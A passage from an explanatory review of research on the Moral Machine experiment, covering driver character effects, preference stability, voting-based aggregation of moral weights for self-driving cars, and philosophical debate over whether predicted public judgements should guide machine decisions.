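| Rule followed instead of broken | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

Across both formats, character changed the ethicists' ratings by 1.21 standard deviations and a collision changed them by 0.53. Rule-following made almost no difference on average (0.07), because its positive effect in the videos cancelled out its negative effect in the texts. Among students, the figures were 1.16 for character, 0.31 for rules and 0.26 for collisions. If the students' effects are additive, a caring parent who runs a light and has a minor crash scores about 1.7 points higher than an abusive parent who stops and arrives safely.

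The size of the character effect depends on how the researchers portrayed good and bad people. Their bad drivers were an abusive parent and a violent animal hater, while the collisions were minor. Subtler characters or worse crashes could well reverse the ranking. The format may also have mattered, because a video has to show cruelty that a text can mention in a few words.

Ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rules, which is harder to explain. An earlier study with the same texts and a similar sample had found the expected preference for drivers who followed them. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen the violations as trivial, but say they have no compelling explanation. Until somebody finds one, a modeller shouldn't assume that a weight for rule-following learned from text also applies to what people see on the road.

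Ethicists who preferred different moral theories did not detectably differ in how they used the three parts. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign for designing cars around shared judgements, though the theories differ little in what they imply about these stories.

All the drivers in these stories were human. Cecchini and colleagues think people might treat the way a self-driving car accelerates, brakes and gives way much as they treat a human driver's character, and so judge a car that drives aggressively more harshly than one that drives considerately and has the same accident. If so, models fitted to driving dilemmas leave out something important, because a picture of two possible crashes doesn't show how the car drove beforehand. Nobody yet knows how large the effect would be for self-driving cars.

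### Would people give the same answer again?

A model's weights are useful for predicting people's future choices only if their values are reasonably stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler and colleagues, 2024) describes unstable answers as a problem for computational methods that learn people's preferences. Its cases are not about driving, so they don't show how stable people's answers to the Moral Machine are.

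Some instability in people's answers is compatible with the models. If a respondent has a probability of 0.73 of saving a child instead of an adult, she will give different answers on two occasions 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), even if her values never change. With a probability of 0.95, this falls to about 10%. Instability becomes a problem when people change their answers more often than this, because their weights must then have changed between the two occasions.

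To test this for driving, researchers would have to give the same people the same dilemmas weeks or months apart and compare the number of changed answers with the number the fitted model predicts. The driving studies described here offer only hints from single sessions. In Bergmann and colleagues' experiment, 24% of participants fitted none of the three self-sacrifice strategies, for example because they sacrificed themselves for every group except a medium-sized one. In Frank and colleagues' Danish study, the order of the dilemmas had no effect, which suggests that people's preferences at least didn't drift as they answered.

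Unstable answers matter most for a system that has to learn from a few questions. Active learning reduces the number of questions by choosing each one based on the previous answers, so a mistake in an early answer may lead the system to ask its remaining questions about the wrong part of the problem. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that whether to use active learning depends on how much people's preferences and responses are likely to vary.

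### Which doubts could more data remove?

Repeated sessions would show how stable people's answers are, and more representative samples would show how much website volunteers differ from other people. Experiments with many combinations of risk could replace the assumption that people multiply utilities by probabilities. Similar experiments with self-driving cars could measure whether people treat driving style as character. These studies would improve the models, but the models would still describe people's answers to dilemmas.

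Another forty million forced choices would make the estimates more precise for people who had to choose, but would not settle whether respondents should have had the option of equal treatment. Nor would they settle which viewpoint respondents should take, or whether they should judge one crash or set a policy for every car. A woman might save the child in a given dilemma, vote for cars that ignore age, and buy one that protects her own family, and each answer could be sincere and stable. A researcher who wants to predict sales should ask her about buying, and one who wants to predict public outrage after a crash should ask how she would judge it as a bystander. No survey can establish which of her answers ought to determine how the car behaves.

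## How could many people's judgements be combined into one choice?

Kim and colleagues' model gives each respondent their own moral weights. One respondent may have a 0.13 probability of swerving in the opening dilemma and another 0.62, but the car can take only one path. Kim and colleagues left out aggregation, which means combining many people's judgements or weights into one decision. They referred readers to a method from another group, which included several members of the Moral Machine team.

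### From clicks to a decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a four-step system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. The first step is to collect choices between pairs of options. They used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, whom they call voters.

The second step fits a model to each voter. It describes an option x by 23 numbers, which count the characters of each type and in total, and record whether they are passengers and what the signal shows. The option's utility to a voter varies randomly around an average of w·x, the sum of these numbers multiplied by her moral weights w. The probability that she prefers x to another option z is then

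P(x over z) = Φ(w·(x − z))

Here Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S shape as the logistic choice rule. The fitted weights are the ones that make her answers most probable.

The third step averages the weights of all N voters:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)/N

This happens in advance, because a car could not run 1.3 million models in the moment before a crash. In the fourth step, the car calculates w̄·x for each available option and takes the one with the highest value. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this method only as a last resort, when no manoeuvre avoids the harm and the law does not settle what to do.

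Each voter gave about 14 answers, which is often too few to determine how large their weights should be, as with the respondent who saved the child every time. But in the third step, a voter whose weights are twice as large has twice as much influence on the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few, and suggest connecting the voters through a common distribution, as Kim and colleagues do. That would keep the weights to a reasonable size, but it could also change people's votes. For the earlier respondent who saved the child in only three of eight cases, the group norm raised the estimated probability of saving the child to 62%, so her predicted vote would be for the option she usually rejected.

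### What does swap-dominance guarantee?

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, offers many voting rules, which can produce different winners from the same ballots. Plurality counts first places. Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. For each option, Copeland's rule counts how many others it would beat head to head. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that these three rules choose the same winner under their averaged model, so the fourth step can be simple.

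The proof relies on a relation they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Suppose that a car has three possible manoeuvres, and that voters rank them like this:

| Ranking with A above B | Share of voters | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
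| A, B, C | 30% | B, A, C | 20% |
| A, C, B | 20% | B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 15% | C, B, A | 5% |

The share on the left is larger in every row, so A swap-dominates B. A also swap-dominates C and wins under all three voting rules.

The theorem covers every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because a voter moves it up her ranking. Suppose such a rule elected B but not A in the example. We could swap A and B on the ballots of the surplus voters in each row, such as the extra 10% in the first. This only moves B up and A down, so B must still win and A must still lose. But the ballots are now the original ones with the names A and B swapped, so a rule that treats the options alike must elect A. This contradiction shows that no such rule can elect B without A.

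The theorem also assumes that the rankings come from a model in which each option's utility varies independently around its own average, with the same spread for every option. The normal model above and the Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to the logistic choice rule for two options, both meet this condition. In both models, the option with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others, so it always wins or ties for first.

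These rankings are the ones the averaged model would generate, not those of the 1.3 million voters. The theorem therefore shows that the choice of voting rule makes no difference after the averaging, but it can't show that the average represents the voters fairly.

### How much accuracy does each step lose?

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the second and third steps separately. They counted how often each approximation gave the same winner as a Borda count without that approximation.

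| Approximation | Voters and options | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
| Learning weights from 30 answers each | Simulated, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% |
| Learning weights from 100 answers each | Simulated, 10 features, 5 options | 92.4% |
| Learning weights from 30 answers each | Simulated, 20 features, 5 options | 74.6% |
| Averaging the weights | Simulated, 10 features, 5 options | 93.9% |
| Averaging the weights | Moral Machine, 2 options | 98.2% |
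| Averaging the weights | Moral Machine, 10 options | 95.1% |

Because of the theorem, the fourth step adds no further error. The learning step is the weak point, because Moral Machine voters gave fewer answers than the simulated voters in the table, about more features, so their models are probably less accurate than any in the table. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check this, because nobody knows which option the real voters would have elected. The 98.2% figure measures how often the averaged model agrees with the separate fitted models, and it would be just as high if those models misrepresented the voters.

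The researchers expect much of the error in individual models to cancel out across so many voters. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but averaging would not remove mistakes that most voters share or any effect of the question's format, such as having to choose between a man and a woman.

### When the majority and the average disagree

Suppose three voters have utility differences for swerving of +0.2, +0.2 and −1.0. If each casts one vote, swerving wins by two votes to one. The system of Noothigattu and colleagues instead averages the differences, giving (0.2 + 0.2 − 1.0)/3 = −0.2, so the car stays on course.

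Their accuracy test would count staying as correct here, because it splits each voter's vote according to her model's probabilities. The first two voters each give 0.58 of a vote to swerving and the third gives 0.16, so swerving gets 44% of the votes. The 98.2% figure therefore doesn't show how often the average agrees with an ordinary majority.

If we multiply all three differences by ten, the voters almost never waver. Swerving now gets 65% of the split votes, while the average, −2, still favours staying. Votes reveal how strongly people feel only to the extent that people are inconsistent. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a mathematical bound on the resulting loss. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest factor by which the best option's total utility could exceed the winner's. For Borda count under the Plackett–Luce model, it is at most

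β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

where β again measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. The bound is about 2.2 when β is 1 and 5.1 when β is 5, so the guarantee gets worse as voters become more consistent.

Averaging seems to avoid this loss, but only if a utility of 0.2 represents the same strength of feeling in every voter. Kim and colleagues wrote that the method of Noothigattu and colleagues ensures "global utility maximization". The option with the highest average utility does have the highest total, but the total is not meaningful unless voters share a scale.

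We can't tell from the answers whether the third voter feels more strongly than the others. A difference of −1.0 means that she would choose to stay 84% of the time. She may feel five times as strongly as the others, or she may feel equally strongly but answer with a fifth of the random variation. Both would produce the same answers, however many dilemmas she judged. In the second case, her difference on the others' scale is −0.2, so the average becomes +0.07 and the car swerves. Noothigattu and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the random part of utility has a variance of ½ for everybody. A majority vote doesn't require this assumption, but it gives weak and strong preferences equal weight.

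Both methods also have trouble with people who want a feature ignored. Suppose that 90% of voters give no weight to sex and 10% add 0.5 to the utility of a woman. The average weight is 0.05, so the car would always save a woman over an otherwise identical man. Counting votes would not help, because the 90% would split evenly between the two options and the 10% would decide the outcome. In Bigman and Gray's first survey, nearly all the people who were offered equal treatment as an option chose it when the question was about sex. To respect that view, a system would have to let people vote on which features the car may use before they vote on outcomes.

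### What happens to a minority that disagrees?

In that example a small group gets its way because nobody opposes it. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies what averaging does when two groups want different things. Everyone in a group has the same weights, and the researchers scale each set of weights to the same overall size so that neither group counts for more because of stronger feelings. Each set is then an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the two arrows measures disagreement, from 0° for groups that agree on every dilemma to 180° for groups that agree on none.

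The average is a third arrow between the other two, closer to the majority's. The share of disputed dilemmas that the minority wins is

(angle between average and majority)/(angle between minority and majority)

This formula gives the following shares.

| Share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a minority of 25% | Disputes won by a minority of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (30°) | 24.6% | 39.8% |
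| 50% (90°) | 20.5% | 37.4% |
| 83% (150°) | 8.8% | 25.5% |

Averaging is a less even compromise than it appears, because a minority always wins less than its share of the population. The minority loses most where the groups differ most. An ordinary majority vote would be harsher, since a united minority would win nothing.

These figures depend on everyone reporting their preferences honestly. Suppose that a majority of 75% cares only about saving the young and a minority of 25% cares only about saving people who cross legally. Honest reports give average weights of 0.75 on youth and 0.25 on legal crossing, and the minority wins 20.5% of disputes. But the majority can report a weight of 0.94 on youth and −0.33 on legal crossing, as if it preferred to save people who cross illegally. The average weight on legal crossing becomes 0.75 × (−0.33) + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0, and the minority wins no disputes.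 The minority can't improve this result by changing its own report.

Feffer and colleagues proved that this result is general. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that makes the average match its own true weights. If the two groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own report, the majority wins every dispute. By their formula, there is no equilibrium if, for example, a 40% minority disagrees with the majority on more than about 77% of dilemmas. Each group then always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's.

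Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to misreport their values, since no car was going to act on their answers. They would have a reason if a government announced that it would program cars from the next survey. The groups in this analysis report their weights directly, and voters would find it harder to manipulate answers to dilemmas than weights. A voter could still try to cancel a rival group's preference by answering every dilemma the opposite way.

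### Medians, lotteries and taking turns

Feffer and colleagues considered several alternatives but found none that solves every problem. One is to take the median of each weight. A single voter can't gain by exaggerating, because making an extreme value more extreme doesn't change the median. But if voters form two groups, each with identical views, the median is always the majority's value, so the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest.

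Another method is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and uses her weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 25% has a 25% chance of deciding. But this leaves a grave decision to chance and ignores everyone else. A single draw for all cars could impose one eccentric person's values on a whole country, while a new draw for each crash would treat identical crashes differently. Feffer and colleagues also recommend letting people discuss their disagreements, because a better formula can't reconcile conflicting values by itself.

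Proportional voting gives minorities a share of the decisions without using a lottery. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies voting rules for a series of decisions. Under these rules, if 25% of voters agree with one another on every decision, about a quarter of the decisions should match their preferences. Choosing the most popular option each time could let a united 51% win every decision.

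The researchers tried the idea on the Moral Machine's data, fitting one model for each of 197 countries to act as a voter. In each of 100 rounds, every country voted for its favourite among 100 options. The researchers also trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. This model chose the same option as a simple count of votes in 84% of rounds, although it might have been expected to blend the countries' views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally among countries and left the less satisfied ones better off.

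Chandak and colleagues selected options on which countries disagreed, because options drawn at random usually produced very similar preferences. The choice of rule may therefore make little difference between countries in most dilemmas. Their reason for grouping voters by country is also weaker than they suggest. They cite Kim and colleagues as finding that such grouping improves accuracy, but the prediction test in that preprint drew its respondents from the whole site.

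Taking turns works better for a university department that hires someone every year than for car crashes. A pedestrian could die because the minority had lost the last three disputes, although the same car would have spared her a week earlier. A regulator could avoid this by applying a proportional rule once, in advance, to a list of dilemma types, so that every car handled each type the same way. The minority would then prevail on some types and the majority on the rest. The result would still be open to strategic voting, as it is under any proportional rule.

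When a car has three or more options and fitted models predict the votes, the voting rule should also tolerate wrong predictions. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, proved that Borda count is robust to such errors, meaning that it is likely to pick the same winner from the predicted votes as from the true ones. Rules that always follow the majority's preference between each pair of options are not robust. Borda count is the same as majority voting when there are only two options, as in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, so the result is not relevant to them.

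### Who gets a vote?

All these methods need a list of voters, and the outcome can depend on who is on it. In the Danish study by Frank and colleagues, participants with time to think usually saved the pedestrians when they imagined being a pedestrian, and usually sacrificed them when they imagined being a passenger. A group of pedestrians could therefore choose the opposite of what a group of passengers would.

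Noothigattu and colleagues gave equal weight to everyone who answered on the website. Countries with more visitors therefore had more influence, as did the young men who made up much of the site's audience. Researchers can reweight the answers to match a census, as Awad and colleagues did for the United States, but the judgements of people who never visited the site are still not counted. Chandak and colleagues instead gave each country one vote, so a country with barely a hundred answers counted as much as one with hundreds of thousands.

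If the voters are the residents of the country where the car drives, the people who decide are mostly people affected by the result. The choice can also reflect national differences in preferences. But this electorate would normally leave out children, whose lives are at stake in many of the dilemmas, and foreign visitors.

A third option is to give road users votes according to the danger they face. Pedestrians and cyclists could argue that the car exposes them to a risk they did not choose, while its passengers get the benefit. However, most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others. If people voted only to protect themselves, the outcome would depend on how the organisers divided the votes between the two roles.

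The same approach is easier to apply in some other settings. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a system for 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work and dealt with its results. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Cars affect nearly everybody, so a few dozen people could not represent all road users in the same way.

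Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone whom an AI system affects as a stakeholder, whether or not they use it. Advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack the time or expertise to take part. Some groups may deserve more weight than others, and Bachmann and colleagues want those weights decided democratically too, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, although somebody would still have to choose its members. Bachmann and colleagues would also let stakeholders decide first whether anyone should build the system at all, a question that the Moral Machine did not include.

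## Does predicting what people judge right justify a machine in doing it?

Suppose that engineers had solved every problem of fitting and aggregation, so that a car could calculate which option the public would choose in any driving dilemma. Someone could still ask why the car should take that option. An answer needs at least these steps:

1. A model predicts people's considered judgements about driving dilemmas.
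2. Those judgements are evidence of what is right, or they have authority because they are the public's.
3. They apply to a machine's choice as they do to a person's.
4. So the machine should act on the model's output.

The first premise is about what people judge right and the conclusion is about what a machine should do, so the second premise has to connect them. It contains two different claims. One is that public judgement is evidence of what is right, as a doctor's opinion is evidence about whether a treatment will work. The other is that public judgement has authority even when it is mistaken, as a patient's refusal of treatment does. One of these claims might be true, or neither.

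### Who has made this argument?

Few researchers have fully defended the step from predicting people's moral judgements to having machines act on them. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) ends by calling three preferences (for sparing humans, more lives and young lives) "building blocks" for discussing machine ethics, even if policymakers do not endorse them. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) quote this passage in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* and take it to suggest that these three preferences alone should guide how cars are programmed, which is a stronger claim than the passage makes. They also quote the philosopher John Harris, who called the work "useless" and found it outrageous that citizens or companies might decide who dies as a matter of preference, on the basis of such a sample. The 2018 passage, however, leaves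 that decision to policymakers.

Noothigattu and colleagues came much closer to the full argument, because their car acts on voters' average weights, though only as a last resort. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) points out that three of the Moral Machine's authors worked on this voting system, including Edmond Awad, who had said the original experiment's purpose was purely descriptive. LaCroix dates the system to a month after the Moral Machine article, but a version had appeared in 2017, so part of the team was working on the normative proposal before the descriptive results came out.

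LaCroix also lists Kim and colleagues among researchers who use dilemmas to measure how ethical a machine is. But Kim and colleagues measured whether their model predicts people's answers, which is a fair use of the data. Their further claim, that such a model could help to build moral cars, depends on the second and third premises.

### Are these considered judgements?

The idea of a considered judgement comes from the philosopher John Rawls. As Savulescu and colleagues summarise it, the people judging should be impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the interests at stake, and try hard to overcome their prejudices. Someone choosing between two pictures on a website need not do any of this. When Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat men and women equally, nearly everyone did, although most of those without that option had chosen to save women. The first premise is therefore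 reasonably well supported for quick, forced choices, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for considered judgements.

A defender could repair the premise by fitting the same hierarchical model to the answers of a citizens' jury that had heard evidence and discussed the dilemmas before judging them. But a model is useful mainly because it gives answers for cases that nobody has judged. In those cases, its output is a guess at what the jury would have concluded after discussion, and discussion may raise a consideration that the model has no feature for.

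### From what people do to what cars should do

In a 2017 commentary on the virtual-reality study by Sütfeld and colleagues, the philosopher Geoff Keeling raised two objections to programming cars from drivers' choices. He took the researchers to argue that because people's moral judgements vary with context, no ethical truth holds in every context. He read this as particularism, the view that we have to work out what is right case by case, without general principles that cover every situation. One of his objections was that findings about how people judge don't establish a theory of what makes acts right, at least not without an account of how they could.

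The gap he identified is real. People who follow general principles will give different verdicts in different contexts too. For example, someone who follows the principle "harm as few people as possible" would swerve in one situation and stay on course in another. Particularism would also be hard to use in defence of these models, because a fixed set of moral weights is itself a general principle.

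Keeling's second objection applies even if particularism is true. He argued that Sütfeld and colleagues either inferred what cars ought to do from what people in fact do, which is invalid, or assumed that snap decisions determine what is right, in which case they have to explain why. He doubted that they could, because a car's designers have time to think, so we can expect better decisions from them than from a driver in the moment before a crash. He preferred to start from a well-developed moral theory, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, even if the car then went on learning.

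The point about snap decisions has less force against models fitted to Moral Machine data, because the site's visitors were not driving and had no deadline. The logical point applies to every model in this field. It means that somebody has to defend the second premise, though it doesn't prove that premise false.

### Are widely shared intuitions evidence?

One defence of using public intuitions is that philosophers also use intuitions about cases as evidence, as Thomson did with her loop track. Savulescu and colleagues argue that an intuition can help justify a policy unless it turns out to come from prejudice or bias, and that agreement across cultures gives it further support. The theories Keeling prefers also rest partly on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, and there is evidence that the framing of a case influences philosophers too. Anyone who wants to exclude everybody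 else's intuitions would have to show that they are especially unreliable.

How strongly agreement supports a judgement depends on why people agree. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, shows this. Suppose that each of 1,001 people has a 55% chance of judging a case correctly, independently of the others. The majority will then be right more than 99.9% of the time. If a prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time, although the vote will look just as decisive. Asking forty million people would make a wrong majority even more likely.

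We can't tell from the Moral Machine's data whether the majority is right. Savulescu and colleagues mention beliefs that were once almost universal, such as that women should be subordinate, and smaller studies in which people favoured compatriots or discriminated by race when choosing whom to save. So a large majority's agreement is evidence for a moral claim only if we have some other reason to think people judge that kind of case well.

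### Is a predicted vote as good as a vote?

The democratic defence is that people have a claim to help make the rules for dangers on their own roads, whether or not their moral judgements are right. Savulescu and colleagues think that matching public preferences is at least some reason in favour of a policy, although elected representatives can also make legitimate laws that most people dislike.

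This defence fits a vote much better than a prediction. Even if a pollster could forecast every election perfectly, it would be wrong to cancel the elections and appoint the predicted winners. Voters know they are deciding something, can hear the other side, and can change their minds next time. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to think they were making rules for cars, and people who had never heard of the site had no say. A perfect prediction would be nearly as good as the real judgement if the judgement matters as evidence, but a poor substitute if it matters because people have a right to decide.

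Hubert Etienne, a philosopher of AI ethics, makes a broader criticism in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*. He calls the Moral Machine's approach incompatible with a moral investigation and warns that theories of computational social choice are a great danger to democracies. According to LaCroix, Etienne argues that the Moral Machine article and the voting system both rely on social acceptability instead of fairness or rightness. LaCroix adds that people's opinions about such dilemmas may be highly volatile. Rigley (2022), summarizing Etienne's paper, similarly describes the moral compasses that the researchers recorded as "fickle, contradictory, and error-prone".

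A supporter of democracy could reply that laws in a divided society often have to aim at what people can accept, and that voters are fickle too. This is a good defence of a parliament that studies the survey results, debates them and passes a rule. The rule's authority would then come from the parliament, which would have used the model as one source of advice. The reply does not help a manufacturer that puts fitted weights into a car without any such decision.

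Even a real vote may reveal too little about people's reasons. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare referendums with a more deliberative procedure on whether patients' responsibility for their own health should affect their treatment. They find that referendums often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. A click on an answer to a driving dilemma also leaves out that reasoning. Someone who spares the pedestrians crossing on green may think that those crossing on red deserve less protection, or may want traffic rules to be predictable. These two reasons could support different rules for a pedestrian too young to understand the signal.

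### What if the public rejects cars that disagree with it?

Another defence of following public judgement is that it might help self-driving cars save lives. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, write that eliminating at least some traffic deaths is one of the cars' key promises. If the cars' choices offended buyers and slowed adoption, the delay could lead to more deaths than the dilemmas ever would. Engineers would then have a reason to follow the public even where they thought it mistaken.

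But this defence would justify whatever the public insists on. If buyers would boycott any car that did not favour their own ethnic group, and enough lives depended on sales, it would justify programming cars to show that favouritism. Anyone who rejects that conclusion accepts a moral limit that did not come from a survey of what buyers want.

It also needs a model that predicts what people will buy and tolerate, but the first premise is about what they judge right.

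### What if moral theorists can't agree either?

Keeling's alternative requires somebody to choose a moral theory, and the theories conflict. Savulescu and colleagues note that in the ordinary switch case, where turning the trolley kills one person instead of five, utilitarians would turn it and some deontologists would forbid doing so. A strict egalitarian would presumably toss a coin, which gives each of the six people a 50% chance of survival. Policymakers could pick whichever theory or expert suits them. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that public attitudes should carry more weight where reasonable people disagree than where ethical theories converge.

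Of the four defences, this one fits driving dilemmas best, because a car has to act even when philosophers disagree. It supports using public opinion to break a tie between moral theories. But public opinion is clearest where there is no tie, as with saving more lives, which most people and most theories favour. Theories conflict on age, but there the public's answer depends on how the question is asked, since support for saving the young drops when equal treatment is an option. A rule that the car stay on course would also break the tie, without anyone having to rank the victims.

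### Can a dilemma have a right answer?

LaCroix objects to any use of dilemmas to test machines. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data and a measure of performance. If a program correctly identifies 85% of the pictures in a standard collection, other programs can try to beat that figure, because each picture has a correct label. When the Moral Machine is used as a benchmark, the "correct" label is whatever most respondents chose, so a high score means only that the machine agrees with the majority.

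LaCroix thinks that treating the majority's answer to a dilemma as correct is a category mistake that misunderstands what dilemmas are for, because a dilemma has no right answer by design. Philosophers change one detail of a case at a time until people's intuitions change, then try to explain the change. Foot, for example, was not trying to establish how trams should be driven. The conclusions philosophers draw from dilemmas have the form "if your intuitions are like this, then here is why".

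Someone who believes there are no objective moral facts might reply that agreement with people is the closest measurable thing to ethical behaviour. LaCroix accepts this but calls it beside the point, because researchers often present a measure of agreement as if it were a measure of ethics. He worries that an industry could adopt such a benchmark as its standard and then call a car "ethical" because it scores well.

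The warning about labels is sound, but the claim that dilemmas have no right answers is too strong. A question can be hard to answer without lacking an answer, and LaCroix allows that dilemmas could serve as tests if somebody established the correct moral theory. Some of the Moral Machine's questions are also fairly easy. If a car must hit either a person or a cat, with everything else equal, few moral theories imply that it should hit the person. A regulator could reasonably use such cases to catch a badly programmed car, as long as nobody treated passing as proof of good ethics. But the regulator would not need forty million responses to work out the expected answers.

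### Is a car's choice like a person's?

Participants in the Moral Machine experiment judged directly what a self-driving car should do, so their answers are at least about the right kind of agent. The third premise is still doubtful, because programmers decide in advance how a whole fleet will distribute risk among people they will never see, whereas a passer-by at a switch makes a single decision about the people in front of him.

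Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that this kind of difference can change the answer. He assumes that we should turn the trolley to save five people, but still concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put others at risk. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. If he is right, even a correct judgement about the trolley case would not transfer to cars.

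Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, objects that trolley cases make the problem seem to need a moral answer when it needs a political one. Each of us can decide what we would do in a trolley case, but a rule for cars also applies to people who disagree with it.

Philosophers disagree about whether comparing crashes with trolley cases helps at all (Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments against the comparison, including the argument that such crashes will not happen. This fits his earlier criticism of copying drivers, because a case can help test a principle even if a survey of responses to it settles nothing. *The New Trolley Problem* likewise suggests that trolley cases can show which features might be morally relevant,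 and that engineers, philosophers and others affected can use this when they design a car together. This use of dilemmas does not depend on the third premise.

### Surveys as one input

If neither surveys nor theories are enough alone, one could revise both using Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. In this method, we adjust our judgements about cases and our general principles in light of each other until they fit together. In its "wide" form, we also take relevant background theories into account.

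Savulescu and colleagues adapt this method for public policy under the name collective reflective equilibrium in practice (CREP). The first step is to discard survey results that depend on wording, passing moods or an unrepresentative sample. Citizens' juries may then discuss the issue. Finally, policymakers, with experts and members of the public, compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. There is a strong case for letting a preference shape policy if it fits several theories, but no case if most reasonable theories reject it, however popular it is.

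They apply CREP to three of the Moral Machine's preferences, with these results:

| Preference | Kantian equality | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Rejects | Supports | Supports |
| Young over old | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports, at least for large differences in age |
| Women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

"Kantian equality" here means that nobody's rights may be traded for other people's good. The contractualist column uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. With one passenger and five pedestrians, someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the car spares the larger group, but only 1/2 if the choice is made by coin toss. Savulescu and colleagues therefore accept the preference for saving more lives and reject the preference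 for saving women. They leave age for further deliberation, and admit that they have no ready method for handling popular preferences that some theories support and others reject.

Their own application shows how hard the screening is. They found little sign of framing effects in the Moral Machine, partly because they believed that written descriptions had made no difference. But the effects were larger among visitors who read the descriptions, and the Moral Machine also framed the choice by leaving out equal treatment as an option. They also suggest correcting what people say by what they do, for example in virtual reality. That would bring back the decisions under pressure that Keeling thought a car should improve on.

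*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium. Researchers put moral principles and ordinary people's intuitions into a form a program can use, then evaluate what the program does and revise it. For example, a program that allocates donated kidneys might maximise the number of transplants and use public preferences to break ties. If it gives priority to patients in better general health, an evaluation could reveal that this disadvantages poor patients, who tend to have more illnesses. The researchers would then change the program, reconsider the principles behind it, and evaluate it again.

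A similar problem could arise with cars if a penalty for crossing on red fell mainly on people in neighbourhoods with few crossings and long waits. Crash simulations could reveal this pattern, but somebody would have to judge it unfair before there was any reason to revise the penalty. *Computational ethics* includes people's judgements at this stage, so it does not claim that the calculation can replace them. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) likewise denies that wide reflective equilibrium provides anything like an algorithm for moral decisions. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) explains that optimisation looks for the best solution to a fixed objective, whereas reflective equilibrium can also revise the principles.

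### Can a filter remove the prejudice?

A simpler proposal is to fit the model with all its features and then set the weights for sex, status and fitness to zero. Engineers would have to do this after fitting, because leaving a feature out from the start can distort the other weights. Suppose respondents give a weight of 0.2 to being female and 0.5 to being pregnant. Every pregnant character is a woman, so leaving sex out of the fit would add some of the preference for women to the weight for pregnancy. That weight might come out at about 0.6 if the data compare pregnant women equally often with men and with other women. Setting the weight for sex to zero after fitting keeps the weight for pregnancy at 0.5.

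Deciding which weights to delete is harder, because nothing in a fitted model identifies a weight as a prejudice. The strength of a preference doesn't identify it either. Savulescu and colleagues point out that in the Moral Machine's Southern cluster, the preference for sparing people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for sparing the young.

Ethical theories help less than the table suggests, even on whether a car may favour one sex. Behind the veil of ignorance, someone who might be either the man or the woman has a 1/2 chance of surviving whether the car always saves the woman or tosses a coin, so her odds of survival give her no reason to reject a rule that favours women. A utilitarian who saves the young because they have more years to live also has a small reason to save women, who on average live longer than men, and to save fit people if they also live longer. Savulescu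 and colleagues could reply that only large differences in life expectancy should count. They cite an experiment on scarce intensive care in which participants tended to prefer a coin toss when the life expectancies were 40 and 41 years. Utilitarians could also count the resentment such a rule would cause. But the rule seems wrong to most people because it treats one sex's lives as worth less. This objection rests on the Kantian idea of equality, which was overruled under CREP on the question of whether to save the greater number.

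Savulescu and colleagues do not apply their method to status or fitness. The theories would disagree more about status, since a utilitarian might save a doctor for the sake of her future patients. Low regard for criminals, which Agrawal and colleagues call criminal dehumanization, would be harder still to assess, because some people would defend it as a judgement about what criminals deserve.

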